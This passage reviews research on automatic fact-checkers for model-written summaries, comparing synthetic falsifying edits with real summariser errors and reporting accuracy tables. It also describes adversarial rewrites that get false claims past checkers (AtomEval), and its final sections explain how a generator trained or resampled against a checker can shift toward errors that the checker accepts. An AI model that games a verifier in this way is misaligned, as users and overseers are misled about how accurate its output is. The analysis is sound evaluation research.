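|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About" | 15% | 2% | 4% | 19% | 46% | 11% |
| Range | 18% | 5% | 4% | 15% | 34% | 7% |
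| Number in words | 30% | 38% | 4% | 13% | 7% | 9% |
| Random number | 13% | 6% | 0.5% | – | – | – |
| Inverted value | 73% | 33% | 2% | – | – | – |
| Digits hidden | 91% | 87% | 0% | – | – | – |

Results on the wrong versions alone suggest good transfer for four of the six edits. Aarnes and Setty conclude that the gains generalise to unseen edits and that the models learned robust boundaries between right and wrong numbers. They make exceptions for hidden digits and numbers written as words, which they say a model has to be trained on directly.

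When the digits are hidden, as in "The rate fell to ###%", the claim has no number to check, so a model that fails to reject it wouldn't necessarily accept a wrong number.

The transfer is much less impressive when the correct versions are considered too. The model trained without "about" accepted only 2% of the wrong values but rejected 46% of the correct ones. For unseen ranges, it rejected 34% of the correct versions. Some of its success evidently came from rejecting unfamiliar number formats, as with the model trained only on random swaps.

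Balanced accuracy puts the two kinds of mistake together:

| Edit | Trained on unedited claims only | Untrained | Edit left out | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About" | 53% | 83% | 76% | 92% |
| Range | 52% | 84% | 81% | 94% |
| Number in words | 52% | 79% | 78% | 94% |

Adding other edits to the training data reversed most of the decline in performance caused by training on unedited claims alone, but the model did no better on any of the three unseen edits than it had before training. The untrained model's figures may be too favourable, because Aarnes and Setty excluded its answers when they weren't in the required format. They also ran each model only once, so the differences of one to three points may be due to chance.

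Another of their arguments that the models really compare quantities is that training helped most with small changes in value. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points where the new number was within 10% of the old one, but by only 2.9 points where it differed by more than 100%. They argue that a model that merely recognised signs of editing should improve equally on all changes, or most on the conspicuous ones. That is reasonable, although the untrained model may also have had less room to improve on large changes.

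The training carried over to Spanish. On Spanish claims made false by the same six kinds of edit, accuracy rose from 74% to 97%, while accuracy on edited claims that stayed true hardly changed. The 74% figure is uncertain because the untrained model gave a usable answer for only about a quarter of the falsified claims.

None of these experiments leaves an inserted "not" or a plausible name swap out of training, so it is unknown whether training on other edits helps checkers catch these two.

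Aarnes and Setty found that training on edited claims did not transfer to edited sources. They took the model trained on all six edits and tested it on numerical revisions from VitaminC, which change the source but not the claim. Its accuracy was 78%, down from 91% before this training, and it wrongly accepted the claim in 31.5% of the pairs, up from 8.4%.

In a typical mistake, the trained model accepted "grossed more than $25 million" when the source gave $24.9 million. It seems to have learned to check whether two numbers are roughly equal, which was enough for the edited claims but not for a claim that sets a limit. Warning the model about this mistake in the prompt recovered only about half of the lost performance.

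Training on VitaminC alone had the opposite effect. The model reached 98% accuracy on VitaminC but 81% on the edited claims. A model trained on both datasets reached 98% on each.

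## Observed errors in real model output

Kryściński and colleagues give two examples of mistakes by summarisation models. In the first, a news article reported that police had arrested the mother of a quadriplegic man, and the model gave the mother's name to the son. In the second, an article dated the video game Space Invaders to the late 1970s, and the summary put it in 1970. The second mistake looks like a date edit, but the first isn't a simple swap, because the model merged two people into one using only words from the article.

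Falsifying edits are a fair test of whether a checker can detect deliberate tampering, since a person altering a claim can make the same changes. But most of the claims that checkers process come from models that were not told to deceive. Results on edits predict a checker's performance on those claims only if the edits resemble the mistakes these models make.

### Which errors models make

Kryściński and colleagues chose their edits after studying the output of summarisation models. They report, without giving counts, that most errors involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, and that negation errors were less common.

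Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, collected labels for 2,250 model-written summaries, with three crowd workers judging each sentence. They found errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. On CNN/DailyMail, the most common types were entity errors and coreference errors. On XSum, the most common type was information absent from the article, followed by entity errors.

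These categories are BUMP's, so negations and numbers have no category of their own. The workers also agreed only moderately on an error's category, with a kappa of 0.39 even for sentences that all three considered wrong.

On CNN/DailyMail, 74% of summaries from an early neural model contained an error, compared with 23% for BERTSum and 27% for BART, two newer models that build on pretrained language models. Most of the improvement came from fewer wrong names, verbs and circumstances. Wrong references and wrong links between sentences made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Because name swaps, number edits and negations all create errors in names, verbs or circumstances, the better summarisers in this collection made errors that looked less like these edits.

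Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, labelled 100 summaries that BART generated for XSum articles and found that 60% of the errors were extrinsic, whereas the FactCC rules make only intrinsic swaps. They partly blame XSum itself. An earlier study had found unsupported material in about three-quarters of its reference summaries, and a model trained on those summaries learns to add unsupported material too.

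Most of the observed errors on CNN/DailyMail came from compressing or merging sentences. One summary said that two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The summary uses the correct names but misstates the relation between them.

Gabriel and colleagues report a closer match between injected and real errors. They labelled 500 summaries by T5, another pretrained model, and a short list of error types covered 96.37% of the errors. They drew their injected errors from the same types. They also describe non-entity errors, which include negations, as frequent. This seems to contradict Kryściński and colleagues, but annotators could have used the category for any wrong verb, which may explain the difference. The category appeared on the labelling form as "verb error", with a negated verb as the example.

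Models can also reverse a source's meaning without writing "not". Chen and colleagues give two examples that FactCC accepted. In one, a Japanese court halted plans to restart two nuclear reactors, but the summary said it had ordered the restart. In the other, an article said people increasingly use their gardens for barbecues and hot tubs "rather than for tending flowers", but the summary said they increasingly use them for tending flowers. In both cases the model dropped the words that carried the negative meaning. A test that only inserts "not" doesn't cover such errors, though one that deletes an existing negation comes close to covering them.

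In some specialised texts, real errors look much more like edits. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested small models on summarising reports of operations to remove blood clots from stroke patients, and found hallucination rates of 23–25% for four of them. The wrong side of the body accounted for 44.74% of the hallucinations and the wrong reopened vessel for 30.70%. Many of these errors probably consist of writing "left" for "right" or one vessel's name for another, which an antonym or name edit imitates well. Summaries also reversed outcomes, for example by calling a successful operation unsuccessful.

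The misattributed results in papers by AI research agents, mentioned at the start, are similar, since they amount to intrinsic number swaps. Synthetic edits therefore resemble real errors more closely in reports full of similar names and figures than in news summaries that merge several sentences.

### Why good results on edits may not carry over

FEQA is the usual example of a checker that detects injected errors but fails on real ones. On XSum, the correlation between its score and the number of errors was −1.00 for injected errors, but Gabriel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 on 250 T5-generated summaries.

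Most of the gap between −1.00 and 0.04 could come from averaging, because the −1.00 is calculated from only three averages. FEQA's average scores were 23.20, 20.05 and 15.81 after up to one, two and three entity errors. If individual scores had an assumed standard deviation of 25 points around these averages, the correlation across single edited summaries would be only about −0.12 for entity errors and about −0.01 for non-entity errors.

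The human labels were also noisy. Three annotators labelled the same 30 XSum summaries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A single annotator labelled the rest. Pagnoni and colleagues provide better evidence against FEQA. Its scores had a correlation of 0.00 with human judgements on their larger collection, after they controlled for differences between models and between collections.

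For FactCC, the published figures are detailed enough to recover the actual counts. Kryściński and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 74.15% and an F1 score of 0.51 on 503 real summary sentences. Chen and colleagues report that 62 of these sentences are false. Together, these figures imply the following verdicts:

| Real summary sentences | FactCC accepts | FactCC rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 441 true | 398 | 43 |
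| 62 false | 26 | 36 |

FactCC accepted 42% of the 62 false sentences in real model output as supported, give or take about 12 points because the sample is small. It accepted at most 23% of the false sentences made by applying name-swap rules to source sentences. FactCC also accepted 90% of the true sentences, but more than half of its rejections (43 of 79) were false alarms.

Chen and colleagues examined 140 of FactCC's mistakes on this set and on QAGS-C. They attributed 31.4% to details the claim left out and 17.0% to different ways of referring to the same person. Replaced verbs, adjectives and nouns accounted for 12.4%, and numerical inference for 1.3%. In another 9.8%, the human label was wrong, so FactCC may have been right.

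The figure for numerical inference may be low only because few of the claims required any reasoning about numbers, so it doesn't show that FactCC handles numbers well. The list includes both false claims that FactCC accepted and true claims that it rejected, and the counts above suggest that most are true claims it rejected. The example for omitted details is a true claim about a drummer that doesn't name his band. The example for numerical inference is also true, since the source gives the date as 31 October 2014 and the claim says "in 2014".

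Pagnoni and colleagues found that FactCC's scores were nearly uncorrelated with coreference errors and wrong links between sentences, even though its training data included pronoun swaps. They also found that entailment checkers, including FactCC, did better on CNN/DailyMail summaries by older models than on those by pretrained ones. They conclude that artificial errors are closest to the older models' mistakes.

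Goyal and Durrett tested the transfer from artificial to real errors directly. They trained three checker designs on about 50,000 examples made with the FactCC rules. They also trained them on 40,000 examples from a paraphrasing model, treating its tenth-best paraphrase of a summary as likely to contain errors. Finally, they trained them on 2,000 XSum summaries with human labels. The table gives balanced accuracy on real summaries, and the ranges cover the three designs:

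| Training data | Real CNN/DailyMail summaries | Real XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC edits | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| Human-labelled XSum summaries | at most 56% | 66–79% |

The CNN/DailyMail checkers scored above 90% on new artificial examples of the kind used in training. Checkers trained on artificial errors did little better than chance on real XSum summaries. Training on 2,000 human labels worked far better than training on tens of thousands of artificial examples, especially when the labels marked the unsupported words. DAE reached 78.7% with these word-level labels and 70.9% with only a verdict for each summary.

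The last row also shows that the use of artificial errors is only part of the problem. Checkers trained on real XSum errors were almost useless on CNN/DailyMail, where those trained on FactCC's edits did much better. A checker's performance on real errors from one kind of text may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on another kind.

### Whether the edited claims are really false

Chen and colleagues checked AdvFact by hand and found wrong labels on 10% of the antonym claims, 4% of the name claims and 2% of the number claims.

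Such labels hardly affect the result for a weak checker but would badly distort it for a good one. Correcting for them would lower FactCC's false-support rate on antonym edits to source sentences from 65% to only about 64%. But a judge that accepts 1% of false claims and 99% of true ones would have a measured false-support rate of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99% = 10.8%, almost all of it due to the labels.

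*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can be much worse when a language model rewrites claims freely. Two models reworded 400 false claims from FEVER to get them past a checker while keeping them false, whereas a falsifying edit starts with a true claim. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, although the evidence gives 2007. Mistral-7B's version changed the year to 2007 and added that filming took place in 2005. The checker's verdict changed, so the rewrite counts as a successful attack under the usual measure, even though it no longer contains the original false claim.

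Cen and colleagues therefore count a success only if the original false claim can still be recovered from the rewrite. Their program splits both texts into simple statements and tests whether the rewrite entails each original statement, with extra checks for dates, quantities and similar details. The table shows some of the results against two checkers trained on FEVER:

| Type of rewrite | Rewriting model | Checker | Verdict changed | Verdict changed and original claim kept |
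|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details removed or weakened | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.40% | 0.27% |
| Details removed or weakened | GPT-4.1 | Gemma-7B | 41.07% | 2.13% |
| More complex wording | Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.03% | 15.11% |
| More complex wording | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.10% | 51.66% |

In the first row, 294 of 375 rewrites seemed to succeed, but only one kept the false claim. In the last row, however, most of GPT-4.1's apparent successes were genuine.

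The program agreed with human labels on 87.5% of a sample of 400 rewrites, and about a fifth of the rewrites it passed had lost the original claim. These errors are too small to explain the gap in the first row. A further test also supports this. Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 restore the false claim in 40 failed rewrites that had changed a checker's verdict, and only nine of the repaired versions still got past the checker.

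Filtering by similarity to the original claim didn't solve the problem. In the second row, a common similarity threshold lowered the apparent success rate only from 41.07% to 40.27%. A rewrite can stay close to the original sentence and still lose the detail that made it false. Benchmarks of falsifying edits have a similar risk, because an edit meant to make a claim false can leave it true. This is a good reason to prefer benchmarks such as SummEdits and BUMP, in which people checked each edited claim.

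### From error rates to accepted falsehoods

The share of accepted claims that are false depends on how often the generator writes false claims, as well as on the checker's false-support rate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims, of which 5% are false, and a checker accepts 20% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones. It accepts 10 of the 50 false claims and 855 of the 950 true ones, so about 1.2% of the accepted claims are false.

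The frequency of each type of error matters in the same way. If only one of those 50 false claims contains a negation error, a checker that misses every negation error lets through just one claim for that reason. A checker with a moderate weakness on names could let through far more if 30 of the 50 contain name errors.

The starting share of false output varies enormously. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Here is what the same invented checker would do at those rates and at the two from FRANK:

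| False before checking | False among accepted |
|---|---|
| 1.47% (lowest medical rate) | 0.3% |
| 5% (the example above) | 1.2% |
| 43% (CNN/DailyMail summaries in FRANK) | 14% |
| 61.6% (highest medical rate) | 26% |
| 92% (XSum summaries in FRANK) | 72% |

The rows can't be used to compare model quality, because the FRANK rates count summaries with at least one error and the medical studies may define hallucination differently. They do show that a checker that is adequate for one generator can be useless for another.

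### When the checker's verdict shapes the generator

The 1.2% figure assumes that the checker examines each claim once and doesn't influence what the generator writes. That assumption fails in a common setup where the generator writes a new version whenever the checker rejects a claim.

Resampling is harmless if the errors are random. If every new version has the same 5% chance of being false, about 1.2% of accepted claims are still false, however many attempts it takes. But suppose the generator gets 50 of the 1,000 topics wrong every time. Each new wording of a false claim has a 20% chance of acceptance, so after ten independent attempts the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The checker then accepts false claims on about 45 of the 50 topics and true claims on virtually all the others, so about 4.5% of accepted claims are false, hardly better than the 5% without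 a checker.

Rewarding a generator when the checker accepts its claims can also change the kind of error the generator makes. Suppose 10 of the 50 false claims contain an error that the checker accepts 60% of the time, and the other 40 contain errors that it accepts 10% of the time. The checker then accepts 6 + 4 = 10 false claims, the original 20%. The reward favours the first kind of error. If training turned all 50 into that kind, the checker would accept 30 of them, and 3.4% of the accepted claims would be false, even though the generator made no more errors than before and the checker had not changed.

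A rewrite can also get a claim accepted by correcting it or by making it vaguer, as when "Smith was in Rome on 12 March 2019" becomes "Smith was in Europe in 2019". The AtomEval results give some idea of how often this happens. Averaged over the ten combinations of rewriting model and rewriting style, 35% of the rewrites changed the Gemma-7B checker's verdict, but only 4.8% changed it and kept the original false claim. For the BERT checker, the figures were 40% and 14%. Most of the other successful rewrites weakened the claim or moved it towards the evidence, although some also contained new errors. The rewriting models received no feedback from the checkers, so training against a checker could produce very different proportions.

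Goyal and Durrett used the checker DAE to improve a summariser. They ran DAE on XSum's reference summaries and excluded the words it marked as unsupported from the summariser's training objective. The share of summary sentences with an error, according to DAE, fell from 74.0% to 61.4% with the new model. Because DAE had helped train that model, its results weren't independent evidence of improvement, so Goyal and Durrett also had seven people judge the summaries of each of 50 articles. The average share of "factual" verdicts rose from 37.4% to 46.5%, which confirms the improvement, at least on this small sample.

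The method used DAE only to filter existing text and did not reward the summariser for getting its own sentences accepted, so it does little to exploit the checker's weaknesses. Reinforcement learning with a support or citation reward does give the model that incentive, and can do so over many thousands of attempts.

A user can detect such a shift by having people label a sample of accepted claims after the generator changes. In the example above, 500 accepted claims would contain about 6 false ones before training and about 17 afterwards. The checker's acceptance rate would not reveal the problem, because its rise from 86.5% to 88.5% would look like an improvement.
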